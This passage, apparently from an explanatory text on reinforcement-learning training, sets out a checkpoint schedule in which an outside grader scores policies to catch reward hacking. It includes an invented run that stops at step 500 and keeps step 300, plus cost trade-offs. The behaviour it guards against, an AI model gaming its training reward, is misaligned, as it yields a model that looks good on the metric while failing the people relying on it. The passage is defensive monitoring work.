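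4. At each check, have the outside grader score the current policy, and also the best earlier checkpoint by the gap if it has no score yet. Compare the current policy with the highest-scoring checkpoint so far on the same prompts, using the resampling method.
5. Stop if the current policy is clearly worse. Otherwise, continue training, and repeat the extra check after another two checkpoints if the gap still hasn't improved.
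6. At the end, keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score, and measure it once more on new prompts.

The fixed checks are meant to catch hacks that barely affect the gap, so they continue even when the gap raises no alarm. The extra checks are there in case the policy peaks between two fixed checks. If the gap goes flat while the held-out score is still rising, training continues, so a false alarm only adds some grading.

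In the invented run, checkpoints are 50 steps apart, so the extra check comes at step 400. The grader gives a reward of 0.375, compared with 0.380 at step 300. That difference is too small to justify stopping, given the margin of ±0.017 from the earlier example. By step 500, the difference is 0.020, so training ends and the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 300.

A run of 475 steps would need four fixed checks and perhaps three or four extra ones, compared with 19 if the developer graded every checkpoint. If the outside grader is a language model, skipping checkpoints saves little money, and grading all of them would be simpler and probably more reliable. The design makes more sense when the grader is a physician or another expert whose time is scarce. The intervals, the patience and the number of prompts are guesses. A developer could test them without new training by replaying finished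 runs one checkpoint at a time and recording the stopping regret.
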